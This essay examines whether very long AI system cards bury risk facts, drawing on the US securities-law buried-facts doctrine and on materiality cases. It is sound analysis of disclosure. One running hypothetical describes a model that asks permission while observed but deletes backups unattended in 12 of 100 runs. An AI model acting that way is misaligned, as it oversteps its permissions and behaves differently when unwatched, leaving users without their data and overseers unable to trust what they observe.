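# Burying risk facts in long technical documents: when disclosure becomes concealment

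## Long AI safety reports and the charge that they hide risks

Companies that build large AI models publish a report with most new releases, describing what the model can do, how it behaved in safety tests, and what risks the company sees in letting people use it. As the longest of these reports have grown to several hundred pages, critics have complained that a company can describe a serious risk accurately in a place where almost nobody will read it. They argue that a report's length and arrangement can leave readers about as ignorant of the risk as if the company had left it out.

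### System cards, safety frameworks and prospectuses

A system card, which some developers call a model card, is a report about an AI model that its developer publishes alongside it. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019 for much simpler systems, such as a program that detects smiling faces. Their abstract, which Workroom Productions' *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026) reproduces, describes model cards as "short documents" that accompany a trained model. *The Claude 4 System Card is a Wild Read*, a commentary on a later card, compares the original idea to a nutrition label.

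Current cards cover far more. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, has chapters on catastrophic risk, cyberattack skills, harmful requests, the model's safety when it acts on a user's behalf, and alignment (whether the model behaves as its makers intend). It also covers the model's possible welfare and its scores on capability benchmarks.

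*Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) mentions researchers and policymakers first among the readers of model cards, but developers also send ordinary customers to them. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a product page for prospective buyers, refers them to the system card for safety results "in depth". Anthropic's launch post for Claude Fable 5 sent readers who wanted to know more about misaligned behaviour to section 6.2.3.1 of the card.

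A safety framework is a standing policy in which a developer names the dangerous capabilities it will test for and the thresholds at which it will act. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, which its staff must apply when they decide on a release. Outsiders can compare a system card with the framework to check whether the company did what it promised. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model offered only to selected partners, explains how the framework and system card fit together. The company publishes periodic risk reports, and if it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must discuss how that model changes the analysis, "in our System Card or elsewhere".

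Readers looking for a particular fact may have to search more than one document. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic put its full discussion of the risk of misaligned behaviour in a separate document, the *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), and further detail on cyberattack skills in a technical blog post. The risk update came out on 7 April 2026 without page numbers, which Anthropic added three days later.

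A prospectus is the document a company gives to potential buyers of its securities. When a company first sells shares to the American public, the prospectus is part of the registration statement, Form S-1, that the company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Lawyers for the company and for the banks selling the shares do much of the drafting. The "risk factors" section lists what could go wrong for investors, so a hazard that a system card describes as a danger to the public can appear in a prospectus as a danger to the share price. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, and much of the American law on buried facts comes from suits over documents of this kind.

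### How long the reports have become

| Model and date | Pages | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 6 | Pages of assessment, as Workroom Productions counted them; an addendum to an earlier card |
| Claude 4, 2025 | 122 | One card for two models |
| OpenAI o3 and o4-mini, 2025 | 31.5 | One card for two models |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | 17 | Card for a preview release |
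| Meta Llama 4 Maverick, 2025 | 14.5 | A web page, as a browser prints it |
| xAI Grok 3, 2025 | none | No card found |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 245 | Corrected copy, up to the last entry in its table of contents |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | 317 | Corrected copy |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | 212 | Copy as published |

The five rows for 2025 come from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology. The counts for 2026 come from the page numbers in the documents. Small differences between editions are normal. For example, *Overview*, a wiki for navigating the Mythos Preview card, lists the card's length as 244 pages.

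The jump from 6 pages to 317 overstates the growth. The 6-page document, Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*, describes the model as an evolution of an existing family, so it supplemented an older card. The Claude 4 card of 2025 is a fairer starting point. From there, the length grew about 2.6-fold in roughly a year, then fell by a third between June and September 2026.

Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 devotes 119 pages to alignment, 56 to capabilities and 34 to model welfare, according to its table of contents. Its last two pages consist mostly of web addresses that Anthropic blocked during one benchmark. The alignment chapter in the September card is 49 pages, which accounts for two thirds of the overall reduction in length, while the executive summary grew from two pages to four. A developer evidently has a good deal of choice about how long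 these documents are, and can shorten one without shortening its summary.

The space a subject gets does not track its importance either. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release largely because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Yet the cyber chapter of the model's system card fills seven pages, against 91 for alignment and 39 for model welfare. The blog post makes up some of the difference, but a reader who judged the company's worries by page count would rank them wrongly.

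Model and system cards differ even more between developers than they do over time at a single developer. In September 2026 Campsie and colleagues gathered 22 model and system cards with some supporting pages, roughly 476,000 words in all. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, or about two hours of reading at 250 words a minute, and Anthropic's were the longest on average. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) examined the documentation of five leading models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, and found 947 different section names. Information on how to use a model appeared under 97 different labels. A reader who knows where one developer puts bad news therefore cannot count on finding another's in the same place.

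### Omission, half-truth and buried fact

Suppose a developer is writing the system card for a new model after testing how it handles a company's files. In all 100 runs with an employee watching, the model asked permission before deleting anything. When it worked unattended overnight, it deleted the backups without asking in 12 of 100 runs.

It could leave the overnight test out. If the card has no passage on file deletion, this is an *omission*, because nothing in the document states the fact or points to it.

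The developer could instead write that the model asked permission before deleting files in 100 of 100 test runs. That sentence is accurate about those runs, but it is a *half-truth*, a statement that misleads because it leaves out a needed qualification. A customer who relied on it might well give the model unsupervised access to backups.

Or the developer could write the same sentence on page 9 and add a footnote on page 170: "Rates differed in unattended configurations (12/100)." The failure is now in the document, and every sentence is true. But it is a *buried fact* if the customers who needed it are unlikely to notice it there, or to understand from that wording that it means lost backups. Vague wording, scattering the pieces over several sections, or surrounding the fact with dozens of reassuring results can also bury it.

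Omissions, half-truths and buried facts call for different evidence. To show an omission, a critic usually needs something from outside the document, such as a leak, a former employee's account or another laboratory's test. Half-truths often require outside evidence too. It is easier to prove that a buried fact is in the document, since anyone can turn to page 170 and read the footnote, but harder to prove that it was buried. The developer can always reply that the information was there, and the critic then has to argue about who the readers were, where they would have looked and what they would have understood.

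Whether a footnote hides a risk can depend on the reader. A security engineer who reads every footnote about unattended operation would learn about the deletions, but a hospital manager who reads only the summary would not. The footnote would be harmless if the summary described the 12 failures in plain words and left only the method to the footnote.

None of these definitions depends on motive. A tired editor can bury a fact as thoroughly as one who means to hide it. Whether burying a fact should be called "concealment" without proof of intent is a separate question.

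### The dispute over length

Those who favour long reports argue that a short one leaves less room to bury a fact but may omit it, so that even a careful reader can't find it. In the comparison by the Future of Life Institute, the Claude 4 card gave 16 pages to biological and chemical weapons, with more than ten evaluations and human results for comparison. The Llama 4 card mentioned expert tests in the same area but gave no numbers. A 22-page technical report on the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 had no content on safety evaluations.

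Length also lets outsiders check a conclusion against its evidence. *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability* argues that the strongest cards let a reader follow how the developer gets from a test result to a risk classification, and from there to a decision to release. That takes space. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer whose analyses of single cards are often as long as a book, did this kind of checking in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. He agreed with Anthropic that the new model fell short of the company's higher threshold for biological weapons. But he rejected its conclusion on automated AI research, because METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had just estimated that AI was speeding up such research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. He could hardly have challenged the company's reasoning in this way if it had published only a one-page summary. On this view, reports of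 several hundred pages are a norm worth keeping, and pressure to shorten them would mostly help developers who would rather publish less.

The opposing view is that few people read this way. Workroom Productions, which runs exercises for software testers, tells participants that there is "no realistic hope" of understanding a model card in a few minutes. Campsie and colleagues see Mowshowitz's book-length reviews as a sign of how hard the record has become to parse. *The model card as governance document*, an opinion piece on a personal website, calls the card "decorative" in practice and says nobody read it in 2024. That is a weak source for a claim about readership, and Mowshowitz is an obvious exception. A more careful version of the complaint is that many readers stop after the first few pages of a card.

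An error in the summary of a long report can mislead people who read nothing else. Anthropic corrected the executive summary of its June 2026 card 16 days after publication because it had put alignment risk at "low", while section 2.4 put it at "very low". The error made the model sound riskier than Anthropic believed, so it wasn't concealment. But until the correction, people who read only the summary got a different rating from the one in section 2.4.

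Defenders of length can answer that specialists, journalists and reviewers often read the long version and pass on what matters. But Mowshowitz has reviewed so many cards that he now concentrates on what is new, so a risk that a developer repeats in similar words from one card to the next could drop out of reviews like his without having become any smaller. Third-party summaries can also leave out too much. Campsie and colleagues tried to fit the most useful parts of a frontier release onto something the size of a Pokémon card, which requires omitting nearly everything.

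Most of this disagreement is about whether the people who rely on system cards reliably learn of the serious risks, directly or through intermediaries. That can be checked. If they do, length does little harm and the case for keeping it is strong. If they don't, thorough detail on page 170 doesn't help them, but a developer could improve the first four pages of a 300-page report instead of shortening it.

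### The order of the judgement

Someone who has to decide whether a particular document discloses a risk or conceals it can take the question in steps.

1. Start with the test that American courts use when a company has printed a fact and investors say it was hidden. Securities lawyers call it the buried-facts doctrine.
2. Decide which facts in the document matter, and to which reader. A fact that makes no difference to anyone's decision cannot be buried in any sense worth complaining about.
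3. Measure how hard each of those facts is to find and to understand.
4. Look at the evidence on whether readers miss facts placed in that way.
5. Ask why the document is long. A developer may have been thorough, or may have published more than readers could absorb so that something unwelcome would go unnoticed.
6. Decide whether the result deserves the name of concealment, and whether that depends on motive.
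7. Try the steps on real system cards, safety reports and prospectuses.
8. Consider which rules and drafting practices would have kept the risk in view.

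## The buried-facts doctrine in securities law

American securities law lets investors sue a company that omits a material fact the law requires it to disclose, or that misleads them by omitting a needed qualification. Under the buried-facts doctrine, a court can treat a badly presented fact much as if the company had omitted it, even if the fact was printed in an appendix. Investors have won some suits on this basis.

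### How the rule developed

An early forerunner of the doctrine was a dispute over a table of earnings. In February 1948 Kaiser-Frazer, a carmaker that had reached volume production only the previous spring, agreed to sell 900,000 new shares to three securities firms, which would resell them to the public. One of the firms, Otis & Co., refused to take its portion, and Kaiser-Frazer sued and won about $3.1 million at trial. The appeal centred on the company's profit for December 1947. The prospectus gave earnings for the last quarter of the year and for October and November together, so a reader could work out December by subtraction. In *Kaiser-Frazer Corp. v. Otis & Co.* (1952), Judge Augustus Hand reasoned that buyers would rely heavily on the latest results, as the best sign of whether a newcomer could compete. Because the table was so important to the sale, the table itself had to disclose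 fully everything bearing on the company's earnings. It did not, which breached the contract, violated the Securities Act of 1933 and gave Otis a complete defence.

*Kohn v. American Metal Climax* extended this kind of scrutiny to a long document with many appendices. In August 1969 Zambia's government announced that it would take control of the country's copper mines. Roan Selection Trust, a Zambian mining company, negotiated the sale of 51% of its operating assets to the government. It then planned to merge much of what remained into AMAX, an American company that already owned 42.3% of its shares. The other shareholders received an "Explanatory Statement" with appendices before they voted. About 40,000 of them were in the United States, according to the Eastern District of Pennsylvania's *Kohn v. American Metal Climax, Inc* (1971). Harold Kohn, a lawyer who held shares as a pension trustee,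 sued. The trial court found in November 1970 that the materials were deliberately misleading. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld some of its findings and rejected others.

AMAX stood to gain $7 million a year in income, a $134 million improvement in cash flow over five years, and high-yielding assets. The company disclosed these benefits only in pieces spread across the statement and its appendices. Chief Judge Seitz (1972) agreed with the trial court that this was inadequate. The defendants replied that shareholders had been fully informed by a letter from Kohn, which the trial court had ordered the defendants to include in the mailing. Seitz did not accept that a company could meet its disclosure duty by relying on its opponent's material.

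He then compared two facts in the same package. The statement opened with the approval of Roan's bankers in bold type. Appendix Q disclosed that the bankers had relied on data from Roan's management and had made no independent survey of its assets, but nothing at the front referred readers to that appendix. Seitz held that this failure was itself "a material omission". But he found the disclosure of the directors' conflicts of interest adequate, because the company had described them under a bold heading directly after the board's recommendation and had referred readers to Appendix O for the details of who held which posts and shares. Seitz wrote that companies needed some latitude "if nit-picking is not to become the name of the game". Because both rulings involved the same shareholders, mailing and judges, the comparison shows more clearly than most how much a cross-reference can matter.

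In *Blanchette v. Providence & Worcester* (1977), holders of Providence and Worcester stock had to decide whether to give up their shares in an exchange offer. The summary and body of the company's prospectus described the stock's scaled voting rights, which gave large holders fewer votes per share. Those voting provisions had been invalidated, which the company disclosed in a footnote to its financial statements on the second-to-last page. Greco (2017), in *Questions Raised on Required Clarity of Disclosures in SEC Filings*, a review of the doctrine by a Delaware corporate lawyer, reports that the federal court held the summary and body misleading despite the footnote.

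Lawyers now often cite a later case for the rule, the Third Circuit's *Werner v. Werner* (2001), which arose from a dispute within a family that made ladders. In 1992 the Werner Company adopted a plan to award restricted shares to "key employees" and "key executives". It told shareholders about the plan in an annual report and an accompanying letter, which called it "more restrictive and less generous" than many others, but it did not tell them that only ten managers, all members of the family, would benefit. Relatives with minority holdings argued that this disclosure was inadequate. Casemine's *Appellate Flexibility in Securities Fraud Claims*, an unsigned commentary, reports that the appeals court considered the buried-facts doctrine and found the disclosures clear enough, so the investors lost on that point.

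The relatives did better with a separate claim that managers had bought back some of the relatives' shares at about $1,000 each while seriously considering a sale of the company. Less than a year later, the company signed a deal that brought shareholders nearly $2,500 a share. The court let the relatives amend that claim. The claim alleged an ordinary omission, that the managers had not disclosed their plans.

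### The test and its limits

Inquirer Business' law column *Buried facts doctrine in securities regulation* (2015) summarises the rule in *Werner*. A disclosure is inadequate if the company buries a fact in a voluminous document, or discloses it piecemeal, so that a reasonable investor would not realise how the scattered facts connect and what they amount to. The Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears disputes over companies incorporated in that state, applied a threshold in *Cinerama v. Technicolor* (1991). According to Greco, it required a "reasonable danger" that a shareholder would fail to make the connection. This meant more than a remote chance of confusion, but an investor did not have to prove that every shareholder was fooled. Seitz had already refused to let companies defend themselves by showing that some stockholders had spotted the misstatements before the vote.

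The doctrine does not apply if the fact is missing. In a 1971 takeover case, Judge Weinstein considered a registration statement that disclosed "masses of facts and figures" but left out one critical consideration that had weighed heavily with the people behind the share issue. A long document can omit a fact as easily as bury it, so a critic has to know which to allege.

Courts also assume a more diligent reader than most companies probably have. In *Olkey v. Hyperion* (1996) the Second Circuit, the appeals court for New York and two neighbouring states, told judges to read a prospectus as a whole. The investors lost because the prospectuses had warned of the risk they complained about. In 2013 the same court said it reads a prospectus "cover-to-cover". Under that standard, courts would have little sympathy for someone who stops reading a system card after four pages.

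The outcome in *Blanchette* is probably consistent with the assumption that a reasonable investor reads every page, including the second-to-last, because an investor can read a sentence without understanding how it affects another. Someone may read about voting rights in the summary and again in the body, reach a technical footnote among the accounts much later, and never notice that the footnote undoes the earlier description. The test concerns that failure to connect the passages, which can happen even to a patient reader.

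Reading a document as a whole can also help investors, as the Second Circuit's *McMahan & Co. v. Wherehouse Ent., Inc.* (1990) illustrates. Wherehouse sold debentures, a kind of unsecured bond. If a takeover endangered their value, holders could demand their money back unless a majority of "Independent Directors" approved the deal. The offering documents defined these as, in substance, ordinary directors who had not recently worked for the company. Eighteen months later the board approved a debt-financed takeover, the debentures fell to about half their face value, and the company refused to redeem them.

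The trial judge dismissed the suit because what the company had written was literally true, but the appeals court sent it back for trial. Judge George Pratt thought that a jury could find the label misleading because it suggested that these directors would look after the bondholders, when they had a duty to favour shareholders. Disclosure "is measured not by literal truth", he wrote, but by whether it informs or misleads buyers. Judge Sand dissented. He argued that the company had fully disclosed the terms, that the plaintiffs were sophisticated institutions, and that securities law does not require anyone to explain the basics of corporate governance to them. The judges disagreed largely about how much work a company may leave to its reader, and the same disagreement recurs in most buried-facts cases.

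### Why companies often win

The Court of Chancery borrowed the doctrine from federal law in 1985 and has applied it sparingly. Greco's account of its decisions includes four that companies won and one that a company lost:

| Case | Fact in dispute | Where it stood | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Weingarden v. Meenan Oil* (1985) | Stock options the company had recently granted | Pages 30 and 31 of the proxy statement, the document shareholders receive before a vote | Adequate |
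| *TCG Securities v. Southern Union* (1990) | Pending litigation | A footnote in the proxy statement, and the body of an annual report attached as an appendix | Adequate |
| *Cinerama v. Technicolor* (1991) | How many shares each director had committed to a purchase agreement | An exhibit to a filing about the takeover bid | Adequate |
| *Columbia Pipeline* (7 March 2017) | Goldman Sachs, adviser to the company up for sale, owned a stake in the buyer | Goldman's own 319-page filing | Adequate |
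| *Vento v. Curry* (22 March 2017) | Financing fees due to an affiliate of the buyer's adviser | One figure in a table in the registration statement, another roughly 100 pages into an earlier filing | Inadequate |

In *TCG* the plaintiff asked the court to hold that a company may not disclose a material fact about litigation in a footnote. The court refused, saying that whether information is buried is not "logically susceptible to a bright line test". It distinguished *Blanchette*, where the footnote had "radically changed" very significant information in the body. Southern Union's proxy statement also contained cross-references to the annual report throughout. The court therefore found the disclosures "adequate in detail and reasonably accessible to an interested shareholder".

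Cinerama lost because shareholders who wanted exact holdings would naturally look in an exhibit. The Vento shareholders, by contrast, would have had to find a line for $14.025 million in financing commitment fees, learn from a different filing that the adviser's affiliate was providing 40% of the debt, and multiply the two to get about $5.6 million. Even then, they would have had to assume that the affiliate's share of the fees matched its share of the lending. The court expected a company to disclose an adviser's possible conflicts "in plain English in one place", and it stopped the vote.

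*Columbia Pipeline* is harder to reconcile with *Vento*, since the court accepted the disclosure of a fact that the company had left out of its own proxy statement. Greco's explanation is that investors might reasonably check Goldman's regular report of its shareholdings to learn what Goldman owned. He also notes that Goldman held a larger stake in its client than in the buyer, so the court saw no material conflict to disclose. If that second reason decided the case, *Columbia Pipeline* offers little guidance on where a company may disclose an important fact.

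In the losing documents, the company had usually told investors something prominent and reassuring, and had put the fact that would have changed its meaning elsewhere without a signpost. *Blanchette* fits that description, as does the bankers' approval in *Kohn*. The number of pages has not decided any of these cases. A company has a much better chance if the out-of-the-way passage only fills in detail, as with the individual shareholdings in *Cinerama*, or if it has told readers where to look. Requiring readers to assemble a fact from pieces weighs against the company. Greco adds that the tolerance for burying a fact shrinks as the fact becomes more important. That seems right, although it means that two judges can apply the same test to the same footnote and reach different results because they disagree about how much the fact matters.

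Information from elsewhere can help a defendant, but courts do not treat it as a general excuse. In *Alan L. Spielman v. General Host Corporation*, a 1976 Second Circuit case, the plaintiffs challenged the buyer's prospectus over its treatment of how the target company elected its board. The target's own management had sent its shareholders material on the subject, and the appeals court agreed with the trial judge that they had been "inundated" with it. But the court said it was not relying on outside communications alone to justify a misleading document. On this reasoning, a news article about a risk would help an AI developer accused of burying that risk on page 170, but it probably would not be enough.

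### What investors must prove about intent

In the buried-facts test itself, motive plays no part. Motive enters through the statute under which the investor sues, and the requirements differ a good deal:

| Claim | Documents it covers | State of mind the investor must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 | Registration statement, including the prospectus | None, if the defendant is the company that issued the securities |
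| Section 12(a)(2) of the same act | Prospectus and related sales talk | None, though a seller can defend itself by showing reasonable care |
| Section 14(a) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 | Proxy statements | Negligence, in many courts |
| Section 10(b) of the 1934 act and Rule 10b-5 | Statements connected with buying or selling securities, including annual reports | Scienter, meaning intent to deceive or, in most courts, recklessness |

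A company selling shares to the public for the first time is in the weakest legal position. Investors can sue it under section 11 for burying a serious hazard in the prospectus, whether its drafters did so carelessly or on purpose. But directors and the banks that sell the shares can escape liability by showing that they investigated reasonably. Once the company is public, an investor who complains that the same hazard was buried in an annual report will usually rely on Rule 10b-5, and must also prove scienter.

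*Kohn* was a Rule 10b-5 case, and Judge Adams dissented partly because he thought a violation of the securities laws required culpable conduct. Four years later, in *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), the Supreme Court held that private suits under section 10(b) require scienter. *Kohn* remains useful on how to read a document, but a plaintiff could no longer win on presentation alone. *Kohn* might have come out the same way under the new standard, since the trial judge had found the materials deliberately misleading. Seitz also saw, in their description of the merger and the nationalisation, "a studied effort to avoid stating explicitly" whether either depended on the other.

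A buried fact can help either side in a dispute over intent. The footnote proves that somebody at the company knew the fact, which an investor in an omission case may struggle to show. But a defendant will argue that people who want to deceive don't print the truth. To rebut this, investors generally need evidence of how the passage ended up where it did, such as an earlier draft with the warning in the summary. They rarely have it when they file suit, and the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 requires detailed allegations at the outset and restricts access to the company's files until a judge has found the complaint sufficient. In *Werner*, the new evidence was minutes of company meetings that had surfaced in a separate lawsuit, and the Third Circuit let the relatives amend their complaint, citing the strictness of the 1995 act.

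Shareholders who go to court before a vote can sometimes avoid this difficulty. The court in *Vento* stopped the vote, and a judge deciding whether shareholders need a better document has less reason to ask why the existing one is inadequate.

### Macquarie and the half-truth

In 2024 the Supreme Court made Rule 10b-5 harder to use against companies that say nothing. A subsidiary of Macquarie Infrastructure stored bulk liquids, including No. 6 fuel oil, which is roughly 3% sulphur. In 2016 a United Nations maritime body capped sulphur in shipping fuel at 0.5%. Macquarie announced the damage to its business in 2018, and its share price fell 41%. Investors sued, citing Item 303, a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule that requires management to discuss known trends that are reasonably likely to affect results.

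The Court ruled unanimously for Macquarie in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners*. Part (b) of Rule 10b-5 prohibits leaving out facts needed to make "statements made" not misleading. A pure omission, where the missing fact would not qualify anything the company has said, does not violate part (b), even if another rule required the company to disclose the fact. Justice Sotomayor contrasted this with a half-truth. Someone selling land who mentions two new roads nearby, but not a third that might cut the property in two, has misled the buyer even though the statement was accurate.

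Donald Langevoort (2025), in *The Moving Pieces of Corporate Disclosure*, thinks the Court misdescribed the facts by treating the case as one of silence. He argues that investors know Item 303 requires a company to list its known trends, so a filing that discusses two and leaves out a third implies that there is no third. He sees no real difference between that omission and the land seller's. He concedes that a company that openly refused to answer Item 303 would not deceive anyone, since investors would know that something was missing.

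The objection to his reading is that nearly every filing discusses some trends. If discussing any of them amounted to a claim to have covered them all, almost every violation of Item 303 would become a half-truth, and the Court's distinction between half-truths and pure omissions would make little difference. The Court had a similar worry about interpreting the rule in a way that left the words "statements made" without effect. Langevoort expects defendants to argue the opposite, that a half-truth exists only if the missing fact concerns the same subject as something the company said. He describes two 2024 decisions of the Seventh Circuit, the appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, as knee-jerk applications of the Court's narrow reasoning. In a commodities fraud case that year, the same court also recognised that common-law fraud has long covered some half-truths.

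A buried-facts claim can survive even the narrow reading if the company also made a prominent statement on the same subject. Suppose the developer in the file-deletion example were selling shares, and its prospectus carried both the reassuring sentence on page 9 and the footnote on page 170. An investor can argue that the sentence on page 9 is a half-truth and cite *Blanchette* for the point that a remote footnote doesn't repair it. The developer will reply that it omitted nothing. The question is then whether a reasonable investor would have connected the two passages, which is the buried-facts test.

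If the developer deletes the sentence on page 9 and keeps the footnote, the investor has a weaker case under Rule 10b-5(b), because the footnote no longer qualifies any statement about file deletion. The investor would have to find a broader statement, perhaps an assurance that customers can rely on the model with their data. A company that volunteers less reassurance about a hazard therefore gives investors less to sue over, even if readers know no more about it. For the same reason, a plaintiff might find it harder to win today on the scattered benefits in *Kohn* without tying those benefits to some statement about what AMAX was getting. Section 11 also covers facts "required to be stated" in a registration statement, so a pure omission can be enough. The SEC can still bring actions over missing disclosures, though Langevoort points out that its heavier penalties depend on showing fraud.

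Statements of opinion can be half-truths too. Omnicare, a pharmacy company, wrote in a registration statement that it believed its contracts complied with the law, and the government later sued it. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that a sincere belief can still mislead if the company leaves out facts about its basis, such as doubts among its own lawyers, and sent the case back to the lower courts. Developers often word their risk conclusions as beliefs. A sentence such as "we believe the risk is very low" in a prospectus could be challenged on the same ground if the staff who ran the tests had disagreed.

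Risk factors raise a related problem, because companies often write them as hypotheticals. In its annual report of February 2017, Facebook warned that improper access to user data could harm its business. Investors alleged that it already knew Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had misused such data. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, voted two to one to let the claim go ahead. The dissenting judge thought no reasonable investor would read a warning about future breaches as a promise that none had happened. The Supreme Court heard argument in November 2024 but dismissed the case without ruling, so the Ninth Circuit's decision stands. Langevoort would have treated the warning as a half-truth, because Facebook raised the subject of misused data but left out what it knew.

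## Deciding which facts matter and to which reader

Investors who sue over a buried fact must also show that it was material, meaning important to a reasonable person making the decision that the document serves. Any long technical report contains hundreds of facts that fail this test, and a company does no harm by putting them on page 170. American judges have spent decades working out which facts matter to investors. Their standard is also useful for system cards, but it needs adapting because most of the people a dangerous AI model could hurt are not investors in the company that built it.

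### What makes a fact material to an investor

The usual definition of a material fact comes from *TSC Industries v. Northway*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1976. National Industries, which owned 34% of TSC, offered the other shareholders its own preferred stock and warrants (rights to buy shares later at a fixed price) in exchange for their TSC shares. The proxy statement cited an investment bank's opinion, which mentioned a "substantial premium" over the market price. A shareholder who used the market prices printed four pages later would have calculated a premium of 22% on each common share. But the bank had valued the warrants at about $3.50, when they were trading at $5.25. The proxy statement omitted the bank's valuation, which would have reduced the premium to 2%.

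The appeals court had ruled for Northway, a TSC shareholder, without a trial, because a reasonable shareholder "might" have considered such facts important. The Supreme Court thought that test too easy to meet. It required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder *would* consider the missing fact important when voting. The fact need not be enough to change the vote, but it must significantly alter the "total mix" of information available. The Court left for trial whether even the drop in the premium from 22% to 2% met this test. TSC and National argued that TSC's share price had risen since they set the terms in early October, and that on the October prices the premium was 14% even with the cheaper warrants.

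The Court rejected "might" because it feared that managers who could be liable for leaving out anything that might matter would protect themselves by publishing everything, and so "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". A low threshold for disclosure can therefore defeat its own purpose, since each trivial fact a company adds makes the important ones harder to pick out.

*The AI Disclosure Paradox* (2026) compares companies' SEC filings from 2017–2022 with those from 2023–2025 and finds a similar pattern. The number of passages mentioning AI grew about sixfold, but the number describing AI the company was using grew only about threefold, so their share fell from roughly one AI passage in four to about one in seven. Companies were publishing more useful information, but it made up a smaller share of what readers had to get through. The study did not cover hazards or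 test whether readers missed anything, so it is evidence of dilution and not of harm.

*TSC* concerned facts that already existed, but many of the risks in a system card may never materialise. For uncertain events, courts rely on the U.S. Supreme Court's *Basic, Inc., et al. v. Levinson, et al* (1988). Basic publicly denied three times in 1977 and 1978 that it was negotiating a merger, although it had been talking to Combustion Engineering since 1976. In December 1978 Basic's board accepted Combustion's offer of $46 a share. Shareholders who had sold in the meantime sued.

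Basic's lawyers argued that merger talks could not be material until the two companies had agreed on price and structure. The Court rejected that rule and instead balanced the probability that an event will happen against its likely magnitude, "in light of the totality of the company activity". Being bought out is about the most important thing that can happen to a small company, so talks can be material even when they will probably fail.

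The Court dismissed the idea that investors should not hear about tentative events in case they misunderstand them, and approvingly quoted a judge who said this treated investors as "nitwits". A developer that leaves an alarming test result out of a system card because it is preliminary would need a better reason. The Court also suggested judging the probability of a merger partly by what senior people did, such as passing board resolutions or instructing bankers. A critic can judge the importance of a safety finding in the same way. If executives delayed a release or paid for extra monitoring because of it, they will struggle to argue later that it was too minor for the summary.

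### One accident, two answers

Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion sells a model that runs the controls at a chemical plant. The developer's testers find a fault that raises the yearly chance of a serious accident from 0.1% to 0.5%. If the accident happened, the developer would have to pay $1 billion.

Before the discovery, the expected loss was 0.1% of $1 billion, or $1 million a year. Now it is $5 million a year. The extra $4 million is 0.0004% of the company's value. An investor who expected the extra cost to continue forever, and discounted future losses at 8% a year, would take $50 million, or 0.005%, off the company's value. Even if the accident were certain, the $1 billion loss would be 0.1% of that value. The balancing test in *Basic* is looser than multiplying probability by loss, but on these figures few judges would find the fault material.

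Now suppose that 2,000 people live near the plant, that the accident would kill 100 of them, and that the $1 billion represents $10 million for each death. The same finding looks very different to different readers:

| Reader | Decision | What the finding changes |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholder | Whether to buy, hold or sell | Expected loss rises by 0.0004% of the company's value a year |
| Plant manager | Whether to let the model run the controls | Chance of an accident within ten years rises from about 1% to almost 5% |
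| Nearby resident | Whether to object, prepare or move | Yearly chance of dying in the accident rises from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 4,000 |
| Safety regulator | Whether to restrict the system | Expected deaths rise from one per decade to five |

Shareholders weigh the loss against a trillion dollars, and they can spread their money over hundreds of companies. They also profit from the risk. If the plant contract earned the developer $50 million a year in profit, shareholders would accept an extra expected loss of $4 million. *Disasters and Disclosures* (Langevoort, 2019), a study of securities suits after corporate catastrophes, gives this as a reason to doubt whether investors should be the ones to collect damages. It notes that shareholders may have been the intended beneficiaries of the risky business, while the other victims "were simply put in harm's way".

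The investor standard also lets larger developers disclose less about the same hazard, which is awkward because their models probably reach more people. If the developer were worth $2 billion, the accident would wipe out half its value, and the extra expected loss would be 0.2% of its value every year. A court might well call that material.

The $1 billion figure may be too low. Langevoort observes that share prices usually fall immediately and sharply after a disaster, often by billions of dollars. Customers might cancel contracts and regulators might suspend the product. If the accident cost the developer a fifth of its value, the extra expected loss would be $800 million a year, or 0.08% of the company. Investors might also care about the fault as evidence of how well managers run the company. So a safety finding can be material to investors even when the direct damages are small. But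 in both cases, investors care only as far as the company would suffer. If nobody traced the accident to the model, or if the contract made the plant's owner pay, shareholders would lose almost nothing, even though the residents would lose just as much.

In November 2015 the Fundão dam in Brazil, owned by a joint venture between the mining companies Vale and BHP Billiton, collapsed and released toxic mine sludge. Investors sued both companies in New York, alleging that they had praised their commitment to safety while knowing that the dam was at risk. One judge found Vale's assurances too vague to mislead a reasonable investor. Another found that BHP's might mislead, because the company had stressed mine safety "over and over and over", which suggested that it knew investors cared. Langevoort uses the two rulings to show how inconsistent courts are about such statements. Neither judge was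 deciding what people living below the dam would have needed to know.

### A standard for public safety reports

A developer that publishes a system card as a safety report should meet a different standard, though it can have the same structure as the one in *TSC*. A fact would be material if there were a substantial likelihood that a reasonable person in the reader's position would consider it important in deciding whether to use the model, permit it or take precautions against it. All of the harm would count, no matter who suffered it, and the developer's market value would be irrelevant.

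The balance in *Basic* already covers unlikely catastrophes if magnitude is measured in lives. A 1 in 100,000 chance of an accident that would kill a million people amounts to ten expected deaths, so a developer could not dismiss it as improbable. Some critics of AI companies would prefer to restore "might", since residents can't sell their exposure to an accident as shareholders can sell their stock. They could add that a report on catastrophic risk should not omit a danger merely because it is unlikely. But a "might" standard would add little except length, and developers who include everything that might matter can already point to their thoroughness when someone complains that the serious findings are hard to find.

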